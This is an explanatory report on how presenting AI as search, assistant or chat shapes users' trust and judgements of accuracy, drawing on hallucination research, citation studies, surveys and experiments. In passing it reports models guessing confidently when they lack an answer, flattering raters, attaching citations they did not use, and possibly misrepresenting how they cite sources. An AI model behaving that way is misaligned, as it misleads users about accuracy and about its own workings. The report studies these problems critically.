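# How Presenting AI as Search, Assistant or Chat Shapes Users' Expectations of Accuracy

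## What is the difference between a chatbot, a retrieval-augmented assistant and AI search?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, from which it learns the patterns of language and many facts. It then responds to a user's text with a likely continuation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on such models.

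A company can offer the same model in different forms. A chat-only product answers only from what its model learned in training. A retrieval-augmented product first fetches passages from a document collection, such as a hospital's guidelines or a firm's manuals, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A search-integrated product runs live web searches and writes an answer from the results, either in a chatbot or in a search engine. Google, for instance, shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on many of its results pages. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, the written answer replaces the usual list of results.

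Most users never see how an AI product works, so they judge what it is and how far to believe it from its name, category, interface and marketing. With an ordinary list of search results, whether to trust the information depends on the linked websites, as Ouyang and Narechania (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. A conversational system writes the answer itself and selects references to support it, so how much belief the answer deserves depends on the steps that produced it.

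### One question, three pipelines

Take a simple question: when was the American mathematician Claude Shannon born?

A chat-only product only passes the question to the model, which generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution learned in training. If a user asks when Claude Shannon was born, "April 30, 1916" is a very likely continuation, because he is famous and plenty of training texts presumably gave the date. The program doesn't open any document to find or check the date.

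Suppose a computing museum offers a retrieval-augmented assistant for its archive. Software compares each question with the archive's passages, picks the few that match best, and adds them to the model's input with the question. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a small set-up of this kind in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They split their documents into passages of roughly a hundred words, retrieved the best five for each question by matching words, and told the model to answer from those five alone. The model had to end every sentence with the number of one passage, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages weren't enough to answer the question. Given the same passages, the four models they tested declined to answer between 15 and 52 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

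Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, illustrates live search with the Shannon question. The model outputs a line announcing a search, then the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns Wikipedia's article on Shannon, and the model answers that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to the article and a short extract from it. Google documents much the same sequence for Gemini, using the question of who won the 2024 European football championship. The first of the answer's two sentences links to Al Jazeera for Spain's win over England, and the second links to UEFA for Spain's record number of titles.

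The system runs more searches for harder questions and writes the queries itself. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results, search for a particular drug at a particular conference. Google calls running several related searches at once "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention.

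The line between retrieval-augmented and search-integrated products is blurry. Google describes AI Overviews as retrieval-augmented generation, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) also places them closer to that technique than to a chatbot answering from memory. The practical difference is that the museum's assistant searches an archive whose contents somebody chose, while AI search draws on the web, where anybody can publish.

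A product can also switch between types from one question to the next. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for news, prices and other things that change, and answers directly when the request is about established facts. A product following that rule could answer the Shannon question from memory, although the guide uses it as an example of a search. A user who asks for today's exchange rate and then for Shannon's birthday may therefore be using a search-integrated product for the first question and a chat-only product for the second, with both answers appearing in the same window and typeface.

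The main visible clue that an AI product may have answered without searching is a lack of links, which is easy to overlook. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google and to a Gemini model with search switched on. Fifty-six AI Overviews and 121 Gemini answers listed no sources. Some of these answered requests that the model could meet from memory, such as listing the letters of the alphabet. When both products gave sources, on average only 11 percent of the pages listed by either one for a query appeared on both lists, even though Google builds both products on Gemini models.

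### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, all believable but wrong.

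Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of text. Generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, they argue, and they turn this into an inequality:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong. err_iiv is the model's error rate when sorting statements into valid and erroneous, where half the statements are of each kind and the model is taken to classify a statement as valid if it gives it a high enough probability. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small after this stage. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects a person to a date, so if a birthday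 is absent from the training text, the sorting task is close to a coin toss, err_iiv approaches one half, and the bound on err approaches one. A related result is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and his colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Developers who tune models to such tests are therefore training them to guess, and the guesses are worded as confidently as the rest of the output.

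*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside this one. The first is a mathematical argument that no language model can be free of such errors across all possible inputs. The second is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The same paper cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so part of the problem would be conveying those signals to users. Models so far do this poorly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

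### What retrieval adds, including new ways to fail

Retrieval addresses the birthday problem directly, because a model with the date in its input doesn't have to guess. But Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search. If the retrieved passages don't answer the question, the model must still either guess or abstain.

Retrieval also introduces its own errors. The search can find the wrong page, such as one about a different Claude Shannon. This is most likely where good pages are scarce. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) uses the term "data voids" for uncommon or nonsensical searches on which the web has little good material, so poor material can fill the gap. The search can also find the right page but an outdated version, like a company page that still lists last year's chief executive. Even when the page is right and current,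 the model can misinterpret it, taking satire literally or dropping an important condition. Google concedes that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss its context, and OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. These errors come with a link, and a user can't tell them from hallucinations by reading the answer.

### Where a citation comes from

One of the three ways a link can get into an answer is that the model recalls it from training, like any other text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles this way. Such references are at least easy to expose, because the sources don't exist.

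The model may instead write the citation while the retrieved page is in its input, as in the museum's assistant. Or software may match a page to the answer after the model has finished. For example, a 2024 version of Gemini had a "double-check" button that ran a Google search on each statement and highlighted in green those for which it found similar content. Google's help page said the link was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used to generate its response, and Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* added that a page flagged as similar might contradict the answer. The newer *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says only that the links may include content "related to parts of" the response.

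An answer with a link has at least three separate properties. Accuracy is whether the statement is true, whatever source the answer cites. Citation support is whether the cited page backs the statement, and an answer without it is ungrounded. Faithfulness is whether the model drew its answer from the cited source rather than attaching the source afterwards.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a page about the city's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer because it never mentions capitals. A false answer can also have a source that fully supports it. This would happen if a genealogy site wrongly gave Shannon's year of birth as 1918 and a model took the date from the site and linked to it. Support can also be partial. In Anthropic's Shannon example, the extract shown to the user gives his dates of birth and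 death but not his birthplace, so anyone who wants to confirm Petoskey has to open the article. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues also distinguish between unsupported claims that the cited page contradicts and those it doesn't address.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to observe, because an answer drawn from a page looks identical to one recalled from memory with the same page attached. Khan and Bhuyan tested it with a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, though the Ledger passage was still there. On two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, this kind of edit moved about one citation in seven. The model was small, so the figure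 may not apply to commercial products. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, so accuracy can improve without any improvement in faithfulness.

A user who opens the cited page and finds the fact there has little reason to care whether the model used that page or answered from memory. The difference matters to anyone who takes the link as a sign that the model worked from a source. If the model answered from memory, the link doesn't protect them when that memory is wrong. Asking the product won't settle the question, because Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

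### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's reported belief that an answer or a system is accurate and credible. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, whether that is accepting it, acting on it or setting it aside. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) traces the distinction to John Lee and Katrina See, who treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

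Trust predicts reliance only loosely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people may have to use a system they distrust. They review 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and argue that trust ratings can't measure this.

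If an assistant answers ten questions and gets nine right, one user might accept all ten answers, while another accepts the nine correct ones but finds the tenth odd, opens the source and catches the mistake. Both might rate their trust in the assistant at six out of seven, and both ratings would be reasonable, but only the second user exercised any judgment. A new design that raises trust scores may therefore help or harm users, depending on how often the answers are right and which ones people now accept.

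Calibration is the match between how confident users are in answers and how often the answers are right. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if eighty of them are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence tracked their accuracy much better than people's confidence did, even though people could read the models' explanations.

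## How are these products presented, and what do users expect of them?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chat-only product. Since then, chatbot companies have added search to their products, and search companies have added chatbots. Product names don't reflect these changes, so they are now a poor guide to whether an answer came from the web or from a model's training.

### How chat and search merged

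Google at first presented its chatbot as separate from its search engine. When it opened Bard to the public in March 2023, Google described the chatbot as a "complementary experience to Google Search" and put a "Google it" button under the replies so that users could check them. CNBC reported that Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, had told employees, "Bard is not search." Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024, and that May it began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. People who had once left the chatbot to check a fact in Search now found an AI-written answer at the top of the search results. Google introduced AI Mode as an experiment in March 2025, and in an explainer published that month it promised that searching would feel "much more effortless than ever before".

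In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and called it Bing Chat. That November it renamed the chatbot Copilot, a name it was also giving to assistants in Windows and Office. The new name no longer referred to a search engine, although the product still searched the web with Bing. Copilot later became a label on Bing's results page too. In 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania noted that Bing labeled its AI-written health answers "Copilot Answer", while Google used "AI Overview".

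The start-up Perplexity, which launched in December 2022, calls its product an "answer engine", a term that resembles "search engine" but suggests an answer instead of a list of pages. OpenAI added a search feature to ChatGPT in October 2024 without changing the product's name or chat window. The feature was at first only for paying subscribers, but by February 2025 anyone could use it, even without an account. By then, chatbots, "copilots", "answer engines" and search engines could all give users answers written from live search results.

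Google has since been connecting its two AI search products. According to PPC Land, Google began a worldwide test in December 2025 of an "Ask Anything" button on phones. The button appeared at the bottom of expanded AI Overviews and led into AI Mode. Google's *Just ask anything* announced the full mobile version in January 2026. Typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview now opens an AI Mode conversation that keeps the context of the first answer. Google calls this "one fluid experience" and reports that people in its tests preferred it, but gives no details of the tests.

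In August 2026, Google began expanding some AI Overviews automatically. Previously, users saw the first part of an Overview and clicked "Show more" for the rest. Now the whole answer loads at once, with the follow-up box already open beneath it, unless the user has started scrolling. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) describes this as sending searchers into AI Mode by default, while a Google spokesperson quoted there says only that AI Overviews "may dynamically expand" for some queries. Android Authority got the expanded version on desktop whenever it searched for a definition, but phones still showed the short one.

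An AI Overview still turns into an AI Mode conversation only if the user asks a second question. But Android Authority found that some expanded Overviews filled the whole browser window, so the linked results appeared only after scrolling. In those cases, the first screen of an ordinary Google search looks much like the first screen of AI Mode.

Many people who read AI answers in a search engine may not think of themselves as using AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from that February. When asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and only 3 or 4 percent named search engines. Yet 60 percent said they read AI summaries in search results, more than the roughly half who used chatbots. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had read one.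 Search and chatbot use also overlap, since about four in ten adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

### The accuracy notices

Companies attach short warnings to these products. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It stayed on the screen throughout a conversation, and its wording was the same whether the user asked for a limerick or a drug dose, and whether or not ChatGPT had searched the web.

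Google's notice varied with the subject of the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found small print below an AI Overview on a health question that described the answer as "for informational purposes only", advised readers to consult a professional for medical advice or diagnosis, and ended, "AI responses may include mistakes." Google showed only the first part of most Overviews until the reader clicked "Show more", so readers who didn't click probably never saw the notice.

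The marketing has a different tone from the small print. In the post announcing the link to AI Mode, Google promised "a best-in-class AI response right on the search results page" and invited people to find the nearest search bar and "just ask anything". This doesn't contradict the small print, because the best available AI response can still contain mistakes. But users can't judge from either text how accurate the answers are likely to be. A warning that mistakes are possible applies equally to a system that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in ten thousand. The notices also don't distinguish answers based on retrieved pages from those based only on the model's training.

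### What people think happens when they ask a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI chatbots work. They weighted the sample to represent the country and published the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 86 percent knew that chatbots answer questions by writing text.

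Far fewer knew how AI systems produce their responses. When asked to choose among four descriptions of what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt, only 28 percent chose the correct one, that it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". More people, 45 percent, thought it is "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each answer.

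Some of the 45 percent may have reasonably picked the database as the closest option because they had seen ChatGPT search the web, which it had been able to do for ten months by then. The description is still wrong, because a database lookup returns a stored record or nothing. Someone who pictures a database will expect no answer to an unanswerable question, rather than a plausible guess.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the right answer and 44 percent chose the database, almost the same as in the public as a whole. Frequent users did better on a question about how AI learns to write. Among all respondents, 39 percent knew that it had "read" huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought programmers had written down rules. On the question about hallucination, 51 percent of the public knew that the word refers to made-up information,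 while 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18 percent that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users had no advantage here, with 49 percent answering correctly compared with 52 percent of non-users, a difference too small to mean much given the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points.

Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them more than they should. This is plausible, but the results he reports don't test it, because he doesn't compare trust between people who chose the database answer and people who chose the right one. His figures also give a reason to doubt it. Regular users and the general public hold the database belief at the same rate, so if users trust chatbots much more than other people do, the belief can't explain the difference.

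Experts have tried to correct the misunderstanding by sharply distinguishing chatbots from search engines. When Quinnipiac University (2025) released a poll on AI that April, its computer scientist Brian O'Neill warned that systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are "text generators, not search engines". This was true of the models, but all three products could already search the web. A user who has seen the links may take the warning as a reason to ignore whatever else the expert says.

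### How far people trust the answers

Several large surveys have asked different groups of people different questions about trust in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 US adults from August 2025. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on a much larger international survey about news. The Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls, both from April 2025, covered the United States.

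| Survey | What people judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | AI summaries in search results | Those who had seen them | 53% had at least some trust, 6% a lot |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | AI answers in search results | Those who had seen one in the past week | 50% trusted them |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Named AI products | All respondents | 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Copilot |
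| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025 | AI-generated health information | Those who look for health information online | 63% found it reliable, 8% very reliable |
| Quinnipiac University, 2025 | Information generated by AI | All respondents | 22% could trust it most or almost all of the time, 51% only some of the time |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | News from AI chatbots | All respondents | 20% trusted it |

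The Reuters figures for trust in AI search answers and in Gemini cover different groups, so comparing them directly may overstate how much credibility AI gains from appearing in a search engine. Half of the people who saw AI answers in search results trusted them, while only 18 percent trusted Gemini, the model family behind Google's AI Overviews. But the 18 percent is a share of everybody, including people who had never heard of Gemini or had no opinion of it. The Reuters Institute also reports the gap between trust and distrust, which was 7 points for Gemini and 12 for ChatGPT, so 11 percent distrusted Gemini and 17 percent distrusted ChatGPT. Among people who either trusted or distrusted each product, about 62 percent trusted Gemini and 63 percent trusted ChatGPT.

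The same calculation is less exact for AI search answers. Between a quarter and a third of people were neutral and at most a quarter distrusted the answers, so between two thirds and three quarters of those who took a side trusted them. People may therefore trust AI search answers somewhat more than a chatbot, but most of the 32-point gap between AI search answers and Gemini disappears when people without an opinion are excluded.

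Strong trust is rare. Among the Americans in Pew's survey who had seen AI summaries, 6 percent trusted them a lot and 46 percent had little trust or none. "At least some trust" includes limited trust, so a person who reported it could also have told Quinnipiac that they trust AI "only some of the time". In a 2024 poll that Fortune (2024) reported during the US election campaign, 8 percent of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often based on factual information. None of these surveys measured calibration, because respondents weren't asked to judge particular answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

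When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trusted AI search answers, many mentioned speed and convenience. One respondent wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others reasoned that AI must know more because it combines textbooks, websites and scientific literature. Speed is no evidence that an answer is true. Combining many sources is a better reason for trust, but models do this both in training and in live search, so it wouldn't help users tell which of the two an answer came from. Some people said their trust was conditional and described checking answers elsewhere, particularly on topics like health or politics.

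The largest divide in the 2026 news survey was between people who used AI chatbots and people who didn't. Among users, 44 percent trusted news from them, compared with 17 percent of non-users. The Reuters Institute thinks trust affects whether people start using chatbots for news. Good experiences could also build trust, or both trust and use could depend on something else, such as youth or a strong interest in news, which are more common among people who get news from chatbots. The belief in a database is unlikely to explain the gap, since users and the general public share it.

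A third of people who get news from chatbots said they had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. And 35 percent said one reason they used chatbots for news was that they felt they could get an answer to any question. Google advertises much the same thing with "just ask anything". When a model lacks the answer, it can most easily meet that expectation by guessing, a tendency that Kalai and his colleagues traced to the way developers test models.

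Product framing can't fully explain trust, because trust varies widely between countries where companies sell the same products under the same names. Press Gazette reports that in the same 2026 survey, only 6 percent of people in the UK trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with an average of 20 percent. In the 2025 survey, the UK was the only one of the six countries where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. British users see much the same ChatGPT window and Google page as Americans do, so some of their scepticism must come from outside the products.

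### Health questions

The notices are most explicit about health, but people increasingly ask about it anyway. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026. One in five used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least weekly, up from 13 percent in June 2024, and the share who never did fell from 63 to 41 percent over the same period.

A month later Pew asked 3,488 adults about eight possible reasons for consulting a chatbot on health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34 percent of Americans consulted one for at least one of these reasons. Getting information quickly was the most common reason, at 28 percent, and 22 percent chose chatbots because they were cheap or free. A quarter of all adults said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Google's small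 print refers people to a professional for diagnosis, but it covers a different product from the ones Pew asked about.

In the Pew survey, 47 percent of these users called the information extremely or very helpful and 48 percent called it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't measure accuracy, because an explanation of a lab result can calm someone down or prepare them for an appointment and still be wrong in a way they can't notice. People who found chatbots useless for health have also presumably stopped using them for it, so Pew wouldn't have asked them about helpfulness.

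KFF addressed overreliance more directly by asking people how confident they were that they could tell true from false in health information from various sources. For AI tools and chatbots, 56 percent were at least somewhat confident, compared with 61 percent for social media, 77 percent for family and friends, and 80 percent for doctors. Only 14 percent were very confident about AI. Many respondents had never used AI for health, so their low confidence partly reflects unfamiliarity. Even so, a person can consistently believe that AI health information is mostly reliable, as 63 percent of Annenberg's online searchers did, and doubt that they would recognise when it is wrong. That person has good reason to check important answers but no way of knowing which ones most need checking.

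The Annenberg survey also suggests that people judge AI differently depending on its role. Although most found AI health information reliable, 49 percent of US adults were not comfortable with their doctor or other provider using AI tools, rather than experience alone, to make decisions about their care. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, because a treatment decision carries more risk than a summary at the top of a search page. But many people look up their symptoms before deciding whether to see a doctor, so that summary may also influence a decision about their care.

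### Human-likeness and trust

"Assistant", "copilot" and "chat" compare software to a person, while "engine" compares it to a machine. To find out which comparisons people make themselves, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month on the survey platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They asked each participant to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and told them that accuracy didn't matter. After removing responses that seemed to have been written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 common types.

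They then scored each metaphor for human-likeness by having a language model fill in a pronoun. For "AI is a teacher", the model estimates how likely the sentence is to begin with "he" or "she" instead of "it", and the score is

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

where each P is the probability of that word. "He is a teacher" is a much more natural sentence than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor scores above zero. The researchers compared "AI is a friend", which treats AI as human-like, with "AI is a library", which doesn't. They used a related technique to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound. Over the period of the study the human-likeness of people's metaphors rose by 34 percent and their warmth by 41 percent.

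Participants whose metaphors were more human-like, warmer or more competent tended to report more trust in AI and more willingness to use it. Those who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the scores and the metaphor types accounted for 21 percent of the variation in trust, which is substantial for answers a few words long but leaves most of it unexplained. The pattern did not hold for every group. Older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human terms and trusted it more, but women were more likely than men to describe it in human terms and trusted it less. Because participants were asked about AI in general, their metaphors can't show how expectations of a search engine differ from those of a chatbot.

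A smaller survey, *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), did make that comparison. It questioned 173 Americans who had used both ChatGPT and Google, and asked them to think only of searching for information. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. On a five-point scale, the two groups gave Google similar ratings for trustworthiness, 4.2 and 4.0, but daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT at 4.3 and the others rated it at 3.5. Daily ChatGPT users also found ChatGPT more human-like than the others did, 4.0 against 3.0. When forced to pick the product they trusted more, 58 percent of daily ChatGPT users chose ChatGPT, while 83 percent of the others chose Google.

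Participants also rated statements about giving up accuracy for the experience of using ChatGPT. One was that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, "despite incorrect or misleading information". Daily users of both products gave it 3.5 on average, between neutral and agreement, and the others gave it 2.7. Statements about ease of use and human-likeness produced similar gaps. The paper concludes that some users may be willing to trade factual accuracy for a more personal interaction. The wording leaves this uncertain, because someone who likes ChatGPT's conversational style and rarely notices errors could agree with the statement without meaning to accept any particular loss of accuracy.

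Yazan and colleagues also told participants they could answer with a similar product in mind, such as Perplexity instead of ChatGPT or Bing instead of Google. That was sensible for a survey about habits, but some people on the "chat" side may therefore have been rating a product built around web search.

In both surveys, people who saw AI as more human-like also tended to trust it more, but the surveys can't show that a human-like presentation causes the trust. People who already trust ChatGPT may use it more, get used to its manner and come to describe it in human terms. Or people who are enthusiastic about technology in general may rate everything higher, which would fit the finding that the daily users of both products also gave Google slightly higher marks.

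### Does an AI answer inherit trust in Google's ranking?

Long before AI Overviews, people had learned to rely on the top of a Google results page. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues tracked university students' eye movements as they searched. Without telling the students, the researchers swapped the first two results for some and reversed the whole order for others. The students still favoured links near the top, even when the summaries under those links were less relevant to the question. Those who got the reversed lists looked through them more carefully than usual but were still less successful at finding what they needed.

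This was reasonable most of the time, because Google's first result is usually a good one and checking all ten takes effort. One hypothesis is that people now extend the same trust to the AI Overview, which occupies the position the students trusted. If they do, the original reason for the habit no longer applies, because a page reaches the top when Google's software ranks it as more relevant than competing pages, while Google puts the Overview first by design. The Overview's text may also combine several pages or misread one of them.

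The surveys offer limited support for the idea that AI answers inherit users' trust in search. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 19 percent of respondents didn't know whether they had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week, and people who can't tell an AI answer from a search result have little reason to treat it differently. But nearly half of the Americans in Pew's survey who had seen AI summaries put little or no trust in them, so any inherited trust is far from complete. To separate the effect of the position and the Google name from the effect of the answer itself, researchers would have to show the same text to randomly assigned groups, some at the top of a results page and others in a chat window.

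## Does the label or the conversational format change how accurate an answer seems?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same system under the name "search", "assistant" or "chat" and compared how much they believed it. Researchers have instead shown people the same text in different formats, or given them different descriptions of a system before they used it. The format can make false statements more believable, while descriptions mostly change people's opinion of the system.

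### The same text from ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people in the UK. Participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking them.

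The content was the same in all three formats. Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the researchers had planted errors in the other half. Some errors were factual mistakes. Others were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so as not to be noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score.

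The researchers measured the size of each effect with a statistic called partial eta squared:

η²p = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

Here SS_effect is the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, and SS_error is the unexplained variation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. In the first experiment, with 556 people, the format had an effect of 0.11 and errors had an effect of 0.22. In the second, with 666 people, the figures were 0.03 and 0.06. By this measure, the format mattered about half as much as errors in the answer. The comparison is rough because each person saw both accurate and flawed answers but only one format, which makes the effect of errors easier to detect.

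Alexa's answers seemed more credible than Wikipedia's in both experiments, and Anderl and her colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's did too. More important for accuracy, the format changed how well people told accurate answers from flawed ones, though this interaction was small (0.03 and 0.02). People rated accurate and flawed answers more similarly with Alexa than with Wikipedia in both experiments. With ChatGPT, this effect was statistically significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.029, against 0.212 in the first), so the evidence that chat makes people worse at judging accuracy is weaker than the evidence that voice does.

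The researchers had dropped a question about the number of bones in the body because, in the first experiment, people who got the answer from ChatGPT or Alexa rated the flawed version slightly higher than the accurate one. Dropping it should have made a difference between the formats harder to find, which makes the second result a little more convincing.

The second experiment also tested brand names. Half of the participants saw the formats with the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, and the other half saw them without branding. The names made no detectable difference to credibility (p = 0.973), and the format had much the same effect with or without them. But the unbranded versions still looked and sounded like a chatbot, a voice assistant and an encyclopedia. The experiment therefore shows that the name "ChatGPT" adds little once people can see they are looking at a chatbot. It didn't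 test how people would judge the same window if they thought it was a search engine.

Participants also rated how trustworthy they found information from each kind of source in general. Encyclopedias ranked highest, and chatbots and voice assistants did not differ significantly. So participants trusted encyclopedias most as a source, but found the same text less credible on an encyclopedia page than from a conversational product.

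People may judge sources in general and particular answers on different grounds. When asked about sources in general, they can compare reputations, and Wikipedia's was better than ChatGPT's in 2023. Participants who rated a particular answer had seen only one format and could judge the answer itself. Most of the surveys in the previous section asked about sources in general, so respondents who said they distrust chatbots may still believe a particular answer from one.

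### False claims gain more than true ones

A more recent experiment separates true text from false more sharply. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested 405 people in Polish, mostly women and many of them students. Everyone read four short health texts. Two were true: soaking the feet in warm water can help with a fever, and vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. Two were false: one promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80 percent of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each group saw all four texts in one format, either as online articles, conversations with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, and the averages were as follows.

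| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The true texts scored about the same in every format. The false ones scored about 0.4 points higher in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and the gap between true and false shrank from a full point to about half a point. The interaction had a partial eta squared of 0.07, more than twice what Anderl and her colleagues found. Averaged over all four texts, scores for the ChatGPT conversation and the article did not differ significantly, so comparing only the average credibility of each format would have missed the effect.

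Even in the ChatGPT format, the false texts scored below the midpoint of 3, so participants still tended to doubt them, though less firmly. How often participants used language models was unrelated to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts (r = 0.01).

False claims seemed even more credible in the forum format than in the ChatGPT format, so it is hard to argue that people simply believe whatever an AI writes. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suspect that conversation itself makes people less wary. That is possible, but the formats also differed in other ways. The forum posts carried a username suggesting health expertise, which could explain their credibility even if conversation had no effect. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the ChatGPT version had no pictures.

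The researchers also excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say which format they had seen, which may have made the groups less comparable. The forum group ended up with 118 members, against 141 for the article and 146 for ChatGPT, so forum readers may have failed this check more often. If so, the remaining forum readers were more heavily selected than the other groups. The experiment also used only two false claims, about urine therapy and blood pressure, so the size of the effect may depend a good deal on those topics.

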